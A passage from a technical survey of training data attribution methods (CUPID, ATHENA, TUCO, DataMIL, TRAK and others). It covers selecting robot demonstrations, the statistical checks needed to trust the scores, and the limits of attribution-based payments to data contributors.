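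The method only has to rank most of the helpful demonstrations above most of the harmful ones, which is easier than estimating the value of each one. Agia and colleagues tested this on RoboMimic with 1 to 100 rollouts. The average skill level of the selected demonstrations changed little after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and after 50 to 100 on Transport. They used 25 rollouts for the real robot.

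A weakness of this test is that the average skill level can stay the same while the individual demonstrations change. Xu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31 between the rankings from their three scoring policies, even though each policy had 100 rollouts. When each ranking was used to select 75 of 300 demonstrations, any two selections had about 28 in common, compared with about 19 for random selections.

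More rollouts may not solve this problem. The three rankings came from different rollouts and differently trained policies, and the quirks of a policy's training run affect all of its scores. Averaging three rankings, as Xu and colleagues did, is probably a better use of computation than running one policy many more times, though it also multiplies the number of trials on a real robot.

Agia and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise. The most common one subtracts the average return from each rollout's return. With 20 successes and 5 failures, the average is 0.6, so each success would count for 0.4 and each failure for −1.6. This gives the rarer outcome more weight. But on TuckBox, where CUPID had its most impressive result, every rollout failed, so subtracting the average would have made every weight and every score zero.

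Lee and colleagues think part of the instability comes from summing over all rollout steps. A demonstration of grasping an object has little to do with the steps in which the robot opens a drawer, so including those steps mostly adds noise. In a real-world task of picking up a banana, scoring each training step by its best match among the validation steps gave a higher success rate than averaging over all of them. They tested this with their own validation-based method, so it isn't yet clear how much the change would help CUPID.

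### How many demonstrations should the user keep?

CUPID ranks the demonstrations, but the user has to choose k, the number to remove or add. The best k varied widely between tasks. Lift needed only about 15 per cent of its data, Transport did best with less than a third, and the original experiments gave no good reason to remove any demonstrations from Square. Agia and colleagues list the choice of k as an open problem.

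The ranking can't determine which set of demonstrations is best because it treats demonstrations as independent. Suppose three demonstrations have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first two are nearly identical. To choose two, CUPID would select the first two, with a predicted benefit of 1.0. If the second adds only 0.1 once the first is in the training set, the real benefit is 0.6, while the first and third together would give 0.8. Agia and colleagues expect such interactions to matter more as the selected set grows.

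One response is to select for diversity. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) choose demonstrations whose movements cover as many different patterns as possible, without using a policy or rollouts. They report better results than random selection on several tasks, but on Square the two were largely indistinguishable for small sets. When Xu and colleagues adapted this idea and kept 75 demonstrations on Square, the policy succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for random selection. A diverse set can include many unusual but unhelpful demonstrations, so diversity would probably work better combined with a score like CUPID's than in place of it.

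Before choosing which demonstrations to keep, *RoboDrop* (2026) uses a statistical criterion to decide whether the scores are better described by one bell curve or two. Two clearly separate groups would suggest a natural cutoff between useful and harmful data, while a single group would suggest there isn't one.

Lee and colleagues recommend trying training sets of several sizes. This is sound advice in simulation, where rollouts take little effort, but on a real robot it requires many trials, and the best result is likely to overstate how well the method works. Suppose five training sets of different sizes all produce policies with a true success rate of 80 per cent. If each policy is tested 25 times, the highest observed success rate will average about 89 per cent. The user therefore needs to run a fresh set of trials on the chosen policy to estimate its true success rate.

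## Do the gains carry over to larger robot policies?

CUPID computed its scores from policies that had about 24 million parameters and learned one task each. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, so that one model can learn many tasks. One such model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters. The data CUPID selected helped π0, but the scores used to select that data came from the small policies.

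*ATHENA* (2026) computed scores on π0 itself. Training on the two thirds of the demonstrations that it ranked highest gave a much better policy on a real robot than training on a random two thirds. The advantage over a policy trained on all the demonstrations was smaller and could be due to chance.

### What becomes harder

The first difficulty is the amount of computation the gradients require. Each timestep of a demonstration needs its own gradient, and the 2,500 simulated demonstrations in *ATHENA* contain 560,500 timesteps. Projecting one gradient of π0 to 4,096 numbers with a dense random matrix takes about 13.5 trillion multiplications, nearly 140 times as many as for a policy of CUPID's size.

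Gradients can also differ greatly in length between tasks. Dot products favour long gradients, as they did in TrackStar's search, so ranking all the tasks together can favour some over others. The ATHENA researchers ranked 720 demonstrations of six real tasks in one list and kept two thirds of them. This left 115 of the 120 demonstrations of picking up fruit but only 13 of the 120 of stacking bowls.

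Similarly, a module with large gradients can outweigh the others within the model. Lee and colleagues normalise each gradient, which evens out differences between tasks but not between modules, because the whole gradient is scaled by a single number.

A demonstration can help one task and harm another. Demonstrations of dragging a box might make a policy better at wiping a board but more likely to drag objects that it should lift. Scoring the demonstrations and training a policy separately for each task would avoid this conflict, but it would multiply the computation by the number of tasks and lose the benefit of learning the tasks together.

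### Adapting the scores to π0

π0 generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ε to get x = tε + (1 − t)a, where t is between 0 and 1. The model sees x and predicts the velocity ε − a, which points from the action to the noise. To act, it starts with noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards.

As with diffusion policies, the log-probability of an action is hard to compute. *ATHENA* therefore uses the average squared length of the predicted velocity as the output function f, much as D-TRAK uses the squared length of the predicted noise. The influence of a demonstrated step (s, a) on a rollout step (s′, a′) is

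−∇f(s′, a′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a),

where ℓ is the flow-matching loss. ATHENA adds up these influences as CUPID does.

CUPID took the gradient of f for both the rollout and the demonstration, whereas this formula uses the ordinary loss for the demonstration. That makes the sign hard to interpret. Suppose the correct velocity for a rollout action is 1.0. A demonstration that raises the model's prediction makes the action more likely if the model predicts 0.9 and less likely if it predicts 1.1, but the squared length rises in both cases. The ablations in *ATHENA* cover speed, the number of tasks and the balance between them, but not the output function, so the evidence for this choice is how well the retrained policies perform.

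The method then makes two approximations to save computation:

1. It projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, as LoGra does, and never builds the full gradient.
2. It finds the r directions in which the projected training gradients are largest, and inverts the damped curvature only in those directions.

The second approximation can drop the direction that the inverse multiplies most. Suppose the curvatures are 100, 10 and 0.1 and the damping is 1. The inverse then multiplies the three directions by about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.91, and setting r = 2 removes the third. Most scores would change little, because training gradients have only small components in that direction, but the fine differences between similar demonstrations are often in such directions.

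To balance the tasks, ATHENA ranks each demonstration twice, once by its influence on its own task and once by its influence on all the others. It converts each rank to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and multiplies the two. A demonstration with 0.9 for its own task and 0.5 for the others gets 0.45, slightly less than the 0.49 of a demonstration with 0.7 for both. Ranking puts all tasks on the same scale, which kept a similar number of demonstrations from each task in the six-task dataset. But it discards the size of each influence, so a demonstration that severely harms performance on another task can rank close to one that barely affects it.

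### How much faster is it?

*ATHENA* compares its running time with a version that has neither approximation, which stands in for applying TRAK or CUPID directly to π0.

| Tasks | Timesteps | Without the approximations | ATHENA | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30,200 | 446 GPU-hours | 1.1 GPU-hours | 406× |
| 10 | 66,500 | 886 GPU-hours | 2.4 GPU-hours | 369× |
| 25 | 291,900 | 3,297 GPU-hours | 14.0 GPU-hours | 236× |
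| 50 | 560,500 | 8,055 GPU-hours | 25.7 GPU-hours | 313× |

At 25.7 GPU-hours, scoring a model of this size is practical for many laboratories. The speedup is less certain because the older method seems to have been implemented inefficiently. It ran out of memory unless it handled one timestep at a time, and it spent about 51 seconds on each. By the paper's formula, forming the matrix to be inverted takes about 9 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds, yet this stage took 50 GPU-hours. Better code for the older method, such as Park and colleagues' GPU projection, might eliminate much of the speedup.

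The comparison also covers only time. The paper doesn't measure how closely the fast scores match the slow ones or report a linear datamodeling score for either.

### Success rates with π0

The simulated test used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The researchers removed the lowest-ranked demonstrations, fine-tuned π0 on the rest, and tested it in clean scenes and in randomised ones, which are harder. They also fine-tuned π0.5, a later version of the model, on the data selected with π0. These are the average success rates:

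| Share removed | π0, clean | π0, randomised | π0.5, clean | π0.5, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

For π0, removing up to half of the data changed the success rate by at most 2.3 points. Over this range the rate rose, fell and rose again, which suggests that differences this small are partly noise between training runs. *ATHENA* also reports that random removal brought some improvement, so the ranking doesn't account for the whole gain.

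The gain for π0.5 looks much larger, at 10.3 points in clean scenes after removing a tenth of the data. But the policy trained on all the data rang a bell in 6 per cent of clean trials and 85 per cent of randomised ones, although the clean scenes are meant to be easier. Five of the 50 tasks, including this one, account for 7 of the 10.3 points. An unlucky training run on the full data could explain much of the gain, and the paper gives no results for π0.5 with data removed at random.

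The real-robot test had six tasks for a two-armed robot, with 120 demonstrations and 25 trials per task, or 150 trials per method.

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations, one policy per task | 46.7% |
| All demonstrations, one joint policy | 60.0% |
| Random two thirds | 50.0% |
| Shortest two thirds | 47.3% |
| ATHENA's two thirds | 68.0% |

If we treat the trials as independent, the 95 per cent interval for ATHENA's advantage is 7 to 29 points over random selection and −3 to 19 points over the full dataset. Selecting data by score therefore worked better than selecting it at random, but the test doesn't establish that removing data improved the policy. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

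Two single-task tests on the real robot resemble CUPID's experiments with known faults. In the first, the robot had to move a box under a shelf, and the background in most demonstrations was linked to the movement. The robot dragged the box when the tablecloth was dark and had other objects on it, and lifted the box when there was an obstacle and the tablecloth was light and had no other objects on it. Curation raised the success rate from 52 to 74 per cent. In the second, two thirds of the demonstrations of stacking bowls started with the right arm and one third with the left, and the policy sometimes moved both arms at once and got stuck. Curation raised the success rate from 56 to 68 per cent. *ATHENA* doesn't give the number of trials for either test. If there were 50 per policy, which would fit the percentages, the first improvement would have an interval of about 4 to 40 points and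 the second could easily be chance.

### Choosing simulated demonstrations for a real robot

*TUCO* (2026) selects simulated demonstrations for training alongside a few real ones. A simulator can produce thousands of demonstrations without a human operator, but its physics and images differ from the real world. The paper therefore tests whether CUPID's approach still works when the training data differ from the robot's surroundings. It does not test whether the approach works for larger models, because its policies are small and learn one task each, and it leaves vision-language-action models to future work.

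The real-robot version works as follows:

1. Train a policy on simulated demonstrations and run it on the real robot.
2. Keep ten successful rollouts per task. These serve both as the real demonstrations and as the target for scoring.
3. Estimate the influence of each of 1,200 simulated demonstrations on each rollout, using randomly projected gradients.
4. Select 600 demonstrations that support the rollouts and aren't too similar in which rollouts they support.
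5. Train a new policy from scratch, drawing 20 per cent of its samples from the real data and 80 per cent from the selected simulated data.

Using only successes can work even though it ignores the failures. If the ten rollouts are a fair sample of the policy's successes, the average gradient of their log-probability is the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, so a demonstration that makes the successes more likely on average raises the success rate. This holds for exact log-probabilities. For diffusion policies, TUCO, like CUPID, has to substitute a related quantity.

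Step 4 is the main change from CUPID. Suppose three demonstrations have these influences on three successful rollouts:

| Demonstration | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Total | Difference from its own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | (1, −1, 0) |
| B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | (1, −1, 0) |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) |

CUPID would choose B first and then rank A and C equally. TUCO would choose C over A, because A's pattern in the last column duplicates B's. However, the formula also treats opposite patterns as duplicates. A fourth demonstration with influences of 1, 3 and 2 would support the second rollout, which B supports least, but its pattern of (−1, 1, 0) would count as a duplicate of B's.

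The researchers tested each policy 40 times on each of three real tasks: inserting a peg, stacking a cube and placing a model cupcake.

| Simulated data added to ten real demonstrations | Peg | Cube | Cupcake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| CUPID's 600 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
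| DataMIL's 600 | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| TUCO's 600 | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

On the peg and cupcake tasks, selecting by influence improved results by far more than chance could explain in 40 trials. On the cube task, TUCO's advantage over random selection wasn't statistically significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. The selected data also didn't make the policy robust to a change in lighting. With a coloured light strip added around the peg, TUCO's success rate fell to 25 per cent (5 of 20 trials) and CUPID's to 15 per cent (3 of 20).

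The evidence that TUCO beats CUPID is weaker than the evidence that both beat random selection. In tests that transferred policies from one simulator to another, TUCO beat CUPID's ranking by an average of 2.1 percentage points over 18 combinations of task and budget, with a weight of 0.2 on avoiding duplicates. In the paper's results for other weights, the average advantage was only 0.1 points at a weight of 0.1 and 0.7 points at 0.5. If the researchers chose 0.2 after seeing these results, the 2.1-point figure probably overstates TUCO's advantage.

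### Datamodels without rollouts

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects robot data with datamodels, so it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor random projection. It estimates the datamodel's weights either by regression, as Ilyas and colleagues did, or with metagradients, as MAGIC does. Metagradients need far fewer training runs than regression, which makes them suitable for larger policies.

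DataMIL also doesn't need rollouts. It uses the policy's loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task instead, because real trials are slow and metagradients require an output that changes smoothly with the parameters, unlike a count of successes. Loss can be a poor guide to success, so Dass and colleagues compared it with a datamodel fitted to actual success rates. On a simulated task of moving an object past a wall, selecting the top 10 per cent of the data by loss gave only a slightly lower success rate than selecting it by success. Using metagradients lowered the rate slightly further, but the selected data still gave about seven times the success rate of the full dataset, which mixed expert and poor demonstrations.

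Individual timesteps appear only a few times in training, so their weights are noisy. Dass and colleagues reduce the noise by giving one weight to a group of steps, such as part of a demonstration. Larger groups have more stable weights, but the user can only keep or discard each group as a whole. They report a 10 per cent improvement over the best competing methods across 50 simulated tasks. They also selected data for Octo, a policy pre-trained on many robots, and tested selections from a large public collection on real hardware.

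Jeong and colleagues found much smaller benefits from DataMIL when they compared it with random selection at the same budget. They fine-tuned Octo-Small and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on a few demonstrations of each target task plus about a tenth or a fifth of a large pool of data from other tasks. The table includes RoboDrop, which compares gradients during a short warm-up, and PICKER, Jeong and colleagues' own method. They ran all the tests in simulation, with three training runs per result.

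| Benchmark and policy | Random | DataMIL | RoboDrop | PICKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100, Octo-Small | 30.9% | 30.8% | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | 27.9% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| LIBERO-X, Octo-Small | 12.6% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | 15.7% | 16.8% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| RoboCasa365, Octo-Small | 18.6% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

DataMIL's average advantage over random selection is 0.2 points and RoboDrop's is 1.3. Success rates for SmolVLA often varied by several points between training runs, so neither average is good evidence of a benefit. DataMIL also took over eight hours to select data for each target task on LIBERO-100 with Octo-Small, compared with about 20 minutes for RoboDrop.

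These results don't necessarily contradict those of Dass and colleagues. As with QoQ, plainly poor demonstrations are easier to recognise than unhelpful demonstrations of other tasks, and Dass and colleagues' simulated test used the plainly poor kind. Jeong and colleagues also had to adapt the other methods to their own setup, which may have disadvantaged those methods.

PICKER did better with less computation. Because a linear layer's gradient is the product of its input and the prediction error, the dot product of two gradients is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the errors. PICKER gets both similarities by running the pre-trained policy, without computing any gradients. A candidate step with an input similarity of 0.8 to a target step and an error similarity of −0.5 scores −0.4, which means training on it would push the policy the wrong way in a similar situation.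 Selection took about two minutes per target task on LIBERO-100 with Octo-Small. The decomposition is exact only for a linear action module, and so far only Jeong and colleagues have tested the method.

### Do these results replicate CUPID's?

A replication would apply CUPID's procedure to the same kind of policy and data, include random selection at the same budget, and come from a different group. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the CUPID study as a chapter of his dissertation, so it isn't separate evidence. The other studies differ in the following ways:

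| Method | Random projection | Rollouts for scoring | Trials per selection method | Random selection at the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATHENA | Yes, layer by layer | Yes | 150 on a real robot | Yes |
| TUCO | Yes | Yes, ten successes per real task | 120 on a real robot | Yes |
| DataMIL | No | No | 4,500 simulated, on LIBERO-100 with each policy | Yes, by Jeong and colleagues |
| PICKER | No | No | 4,500 simulated, on LIBERO-100 with each policy | Yes |

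The strongest independent support for CUPID comes from the comparison in *TUCO*, where CUPID's ranking beat random selection by 47.5 points on average. CUPID was the main competitor to the researchers' own method, so they had no reason to favour it. They used simulated demonstrations and only successful rollouts, so they confirmed the idea behind CUPID's scores under new conditions but didn't repeat its real-robot experiments. They also reran CUPID's simulated RoboMimic tests, where TUCO beat CUPID by 14 points on Square with half of the data filtered out.

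ATHENA extends the approach to a large model and to many tasks at once. It compares its method with CUPID's only on timing, and never trains π0 on demonstrations chosen by CUPID. The results therefore don't show whether computing scores on a large vision-language-action model is worth the extra work, or whether scores from a small policy would select equally useful data.

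## How should a user run it and check the result?

The most convincing results for robot policies come from comparisons with random selection. Users debugging other kinds of models need the same comparison, because TRAK ranks every training example even when its scores are mostly noise, and people can usually find a plausible pattern at the top of any ranking.

### A debugging procedure

1. Express the behaviour as a number. TRAK can't attribute "the model is bad at foxes", but it can attribute the average log-odds of the correct class over 100 photographs of foxes. Keep a second set of similar photographs for the final check.
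2. Choose the model output function. For a classifier, use the log-odds of the correct class. For diffusion and language models, where this type of function has sometimes done badly, try two or three and keep the one that best predicts retraining.
3. Compute the scores for each test example and average them.
4. Inspect both ends of the ranking, along with a random sample of the training set. If 60 of the 100 lowest-scoring images show night scenes, this means little when 60 per cent of all the images do.
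5. Remove a group of examples and retrain with several random seeds.
6. Retrain the same number of times on the full data, without a random group of the same size, and without the nearest neighbours of the test examples.
7. Compare the results on the test examples that you set aside.

Step 6 includes retraining on the full data because people tend to investigate a model's worst mistakes, and some of those come from an unlucky seed. A new model trained on the same data would probably do better on them anyway.

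### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a wildlife-camera classifier trained on 50,000 images often mistakes foxes for dogs at night. On the photographs set aside for the check, the average log-odds of "fox" are −1.00. The user computes TRAK scores and removes the 1,000 lowest-scoring images, 960 of which are labeled "dog". Many of them are dark and blurred, so the user suspects that bad photographs of dogs are causing the mistakes.

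The table shows the average log-odds after ten retrainings for each training set. It covers two versions of the example, one with 10,000 dog images in the training set and one with 2,000.

| Images removed | 10,000 dog images | 2,000 dog images |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1,000 with the lowest TRAK scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 at random | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1,000 at random, with the same mix of labels | −0.30 | 0.30 |
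| 1,000 nearest neighbours, with the same mix of labels | −0.05 | 0.40 |

Retraining on the full data raises the log-odds from −1.00 to −0.40, so a user who compared the new models only with the original one would attribute an improvement of 1.50 to the removal instead of 0.90.

If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.30, the difference between any two rows has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.28. In the first version, removing TRAK's images works better than removing random images with the same labels, by 0.80, and better than removing the nearest neighbours, by 0.55. Both differences are well outside the margin, so the effect is specific to the images TRAK selected.

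In the second version, removing random images with the same labels raises the log-odds by 0.70. TRAK's advantage of 0.20 over this control is within the margin of error, so the test no longer supports the finding. The removal eliminated almost half of the dog images, which makes any classifier less likely to predict "dog". The user should check the balance between the classes before concluding that the blurred photographs are the cause. Removing a random sample from the whole training set would not have revealed this, because such a sample contains only about 40 dogs.

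*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in real data, where rules automatically labelled texts according to whether a chemical causes a disease. A rule's influence on the model increased with the number of texts it labelled but not with its accuracy. Each rule gave only one of the two labels, so removing its texts also changed the class balance, which explains at least part of the result.

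Random controls should use a new random group for each retraining, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual group. If the user suspects wrong labels, correcting them and retraining tests this more directly than removing the images.

### Computing time and settings

Park and colleagues estimate TRAK's computing time as

M × (training time + gradient time),

where M is the number of models. The gradient time covers computing and projecting the gradients of all the training and test examples for one model. On one A100 GPU, their published timings work out at about 1 minute per model for CIFAR-10, 29 for ImageNet and 64 for QNLI.

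If each model takes 6 minutes to train and 3 minutes for gradients, scores from 20 models take 180 minutes. The check in the worked example needs 50 training runs, or 300 minutes, so it can take longer than the attribution. A user with a fixed amount of compute time should set aside enough for the check first and use the rest for scoring.

With the same timings, 100 separate models take 900 minutes, while ten runs with ten checkpoints each take 10 × 6 + 100 × 3 = 360 minutes.

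Park and colleagues used projection dimensions (k) from 1,000 to 20,000 and up to 100 models. Their settings for mT5-small, k = 4,000 with ten models, are a reasonable starting point. The user can then compute a second set of scores from ten other models and compare the rankings. If the examples to remove are mostly different in the two rankings, it is better to add models than to start retraining.

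### Working from one checkpoint

Many users have only a model's final checkpoint and lack the resources to train other models. TRAK still runs, but its scores are much noisier. On CIFAR-2, under the normal approximation used earlier, one model's scores explain about 1 per cent of the variation between random subsets and rank two of them correctly 53 per cent of the time. With 100 models, these figures are 29 and 68 per cent.

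A user with only one model also can't use random training subsets to help with duplicates, or use other models to choose how many scores to set to zero. Nor can they tell which scores would change with another seed. The scores can still suggest examples to look at, but they are weak evidence of what caused an output.

Saved checkpoints from earlier in the same run help. For a fine-tuned model, repeating the fine-tuning several times may be feasible even when repeating the pretraining is not. A user who wants to explain one particular model and can rerun its training exactly should consider MAGIC instead.

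### When groups don't add up

A user who removes a group of training examples usually chooses it by summing the examples' individual scores. Koh and colleagues tested how well this works for influence functions in logistic regression. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. To make the test hard, they included clusters of similar examples and groups whose members all had a strong influence on the same test example.

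The summed influences ranked the groups well (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 across datasets and outputs) but usually underestimated the effects. The correlation fell to between 0.77 and 0.86 when each group contained the sentences one paid worker wrote for a language dataset. Summed scores therefore seem more useful for deciding which group matters most than for predicting how much the output will change.

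Koh and colleagues also constructed data where the estimate has the wrong sign, so the good results depend on properties of real datasets that nobody has fully explained. They left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. Their results are relevant to TRAK because it approximates a network with a logistic regression, but they don't cover the error from that approximation.

Ranking groups correctly is also easier than finding the group with the largest effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, showed that choosing the highest-scoring examples can fail at this even in linear regression, for three reasons:

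- Influence functions underestimate the effect of examples with high leverage. An example with a score of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of 1.6, while one with a score of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has an effect of only 1.1. TRAK leaves out the same correction.
- Similar examples can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.
- Two examples can partly cancel each other out. Removing either one raises the output, but removing both raises it less than removing the better one alone.

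The last two problems remain even when every individual effect is exact. Hu and colleagues found that an adaptive method partly solves them by removing one example and recomputing the scores before choosing the next. This method also did better in their experiments with classification and nonlinear networks. With TRAK, recomputing the scores properly means training a new set of models each time, so a practical compromise is to remove the examples in a few batches. Five batches take about five times as much computation as one.

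### Duplicates that hide each other

For c identical examples in a linear regression, each with leverage h, Hu and colleagues show that removing all the copies has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Suppose the one-parameter model's training examples are 1, 6 and 6. The average is 4.33. Removing one 6 lowers it by 0.83, and removing both lowers it by 3.33, which is four times as much. The formula gives the same answer with c = 2 and h = 1/3.

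The ratio between the effect of removing all copies of an example and the effect of removing one grows rapidly when the copies are the model's main source of information about something. For fifty copies with a leverage of 0.019 each, removing them all has 981 times the effect of removing one. With a leverage of 0.001 each, the ratio is only about 53, because many other examples help determine the same parameters.

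Duplicates can also defeat the adaptive method. Suppose documents A and A′ state the same fact and document B gives a weak hint of it. Removing documents lowers the log-odds of the correct answer as follows:

| Documents removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| A or A′ alone | 0 |
| B alone | 0.2 |
| B and either A or A′ | 0.2 |
| A and A′ | 1.0 |

A method that removes one document at a time starts with B, which isn't in the best pair, so it can't find that pair no matter how often it recomputes the scores. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) calls this greedy failure, and it happens whenever an early choice doesn't belong to any of the best sets of the final size.

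TRAK trains on random halves of the data, which raises A's average effect to about 0.5 and ranks it above B. But if the data contains five copies of A, each copy's average effect is only about 0.06, and B ranks first again.

The simplest solution is to find near-duplicates before computing the scores and treat each cluster as a unit when removing data. This also makes the removal test more informative, because if a user removes only four of five copies and nothing changes, the fifth copy may be the reason.

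### Examples with large gradients

A few unusual training examples can rank near the top for almost every query because their gradients are long. TRAK's weight, 1 − pᵢ, adds to the problem because it is larger for examples that the model fits badly. Wrong labels, damaged files and very long documents are common causes.

A user can check whether a ranking is specific to its query by computing scores for some unrelated queries and comparing the top images. In a training set of 50,000 images, two lists of 100 chosen at random would share 0.2 images on average. If the 100 highest-scoring images for foxes share 60 with the 100 highest for owls, the ranking mostly reflects the images' general influence, not their specific influence on foxes.

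One solution is to scale each gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does. Another is to subtract each training example's average score over many unrelated queries. But some unusual examples do have a large effect on the model, and both solutions can hide them. The user can decide whether to apply a correction by running the removal test with and without it.

### Without the model's weights or the full data

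People outside a company often can't compute gradients for its model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests whether they can instead use a proxy, a different model they train on the same data. The researchers computed TRAK scores on each proxy and compared the predictions from those scores with the outputs of 50 versions of the target model, each trained on a random subset of the data. The targets were GPT-2, an image classifier and a model that generates piano music.

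| Target | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to the target | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 100% | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9-Small | 25% | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple fully connected network | 4% | 0.052 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 100% | 0.458 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 52% | 0.448 |
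| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 149% | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3% | 0.104 |

A smaller proxy with a similar design can work almost as well as an exact copy of the target model. The researchers conclude that an outsider mainly needs to know the target's architecture family. That may not always be enough, since ResNet-18 and the nine-layer Music Transformer did much worse than smaller proxies despite belonging to the same broad families as their targets.

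The researchers queried the target model and used its outputs to train proxies that imitated it more closely, but the proxies' linear datamodeling scores hardly improved. The ResNet-9 copy's score rose only from 0.324 to 0.332. Two models can produce similar outputs and still have very different gradients.

The same study found that TRAK scores from randomly initialised networks predicted the results of retraining better than chance. For GPT-2, scores from the pre-trained model did slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned one (0.182 against 0.161). Training on the top-ranked 60 per cent of the data gave a similar loss whichever of the two models ranked it, and a lower loss than training on a random selection.

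This lets users select data before any fine-tuning. It also provides another control. If an untrained model gives nearly the same ranking as the trained one, the ranking probably reflects general properties of the data and architecture, and isn't good evidence of what the trained model learned.

These tests don't show that a proxy can explain a mistake made by a particular commercial model. They also assume that the user has all the training data. Someone with only part of it can compute gradients for that part, but can't compare its influence with the influence of the missing examples. A published summary of the data doesn't help, because computing a gradient requires the example itself.

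Customers who fine-tune a commercial model through an online service know their fine-tuning data, so they can compute attribution scores for it on an open model with a similar design. They can then check the result by removing some examples and fine-tuning the commercial model again.

### Paying contributors by attribution

Some researchers have proposed using attribution scores to divide payments among the people who supply training data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* that contributors could inflate their share by slightly changing their data. In the payment scheme they studied, each test example brings a fixed payment to the 100 training examples with the highest scores.

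The manipulated data received 1.9 to 6.4 times its original share, depending on the task and method, and 1.9 to 6.0 times with TRAK. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect in two of three tests and raised the share by about a third in the other. The contributors didn't need to see the final model or anyone else's data, but they did need some knowledge of an earlier model or its training data.

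If a contributor's share of a fixed $100,000 fund rises from 1 to 6 per cent, that person receives $5,000 more and the other contributors together receive $5,000 less, even if the model is no better. The tests used small models, and the largest image classifier was a ResNet-18, so the gain could be larger or smaller for a large commercial model.

Changing the attribution method may not prevent inflated payments. Wang and colleagues also inflated payments based on data Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many training sets. Paying by the number of examples may not reward influence either. Koh and colleagues found that the number of examples a worker wrote for the language dataset did not predict the worker's influence on test performance.

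A fairer scheme could retrain the model without any of a contributor's data and measure how its performance changes, at least for the largest payments. This would catch data that gets high scores without improving the model. But retraining for each of thousands of small contributors would take too much computation, and people who supplied the same information could each appear to have contributed nothing. Until someone tests a scheme that handles both problems, it is safer to use attribution scores to decide which contributions to investigate than to calculate payments.
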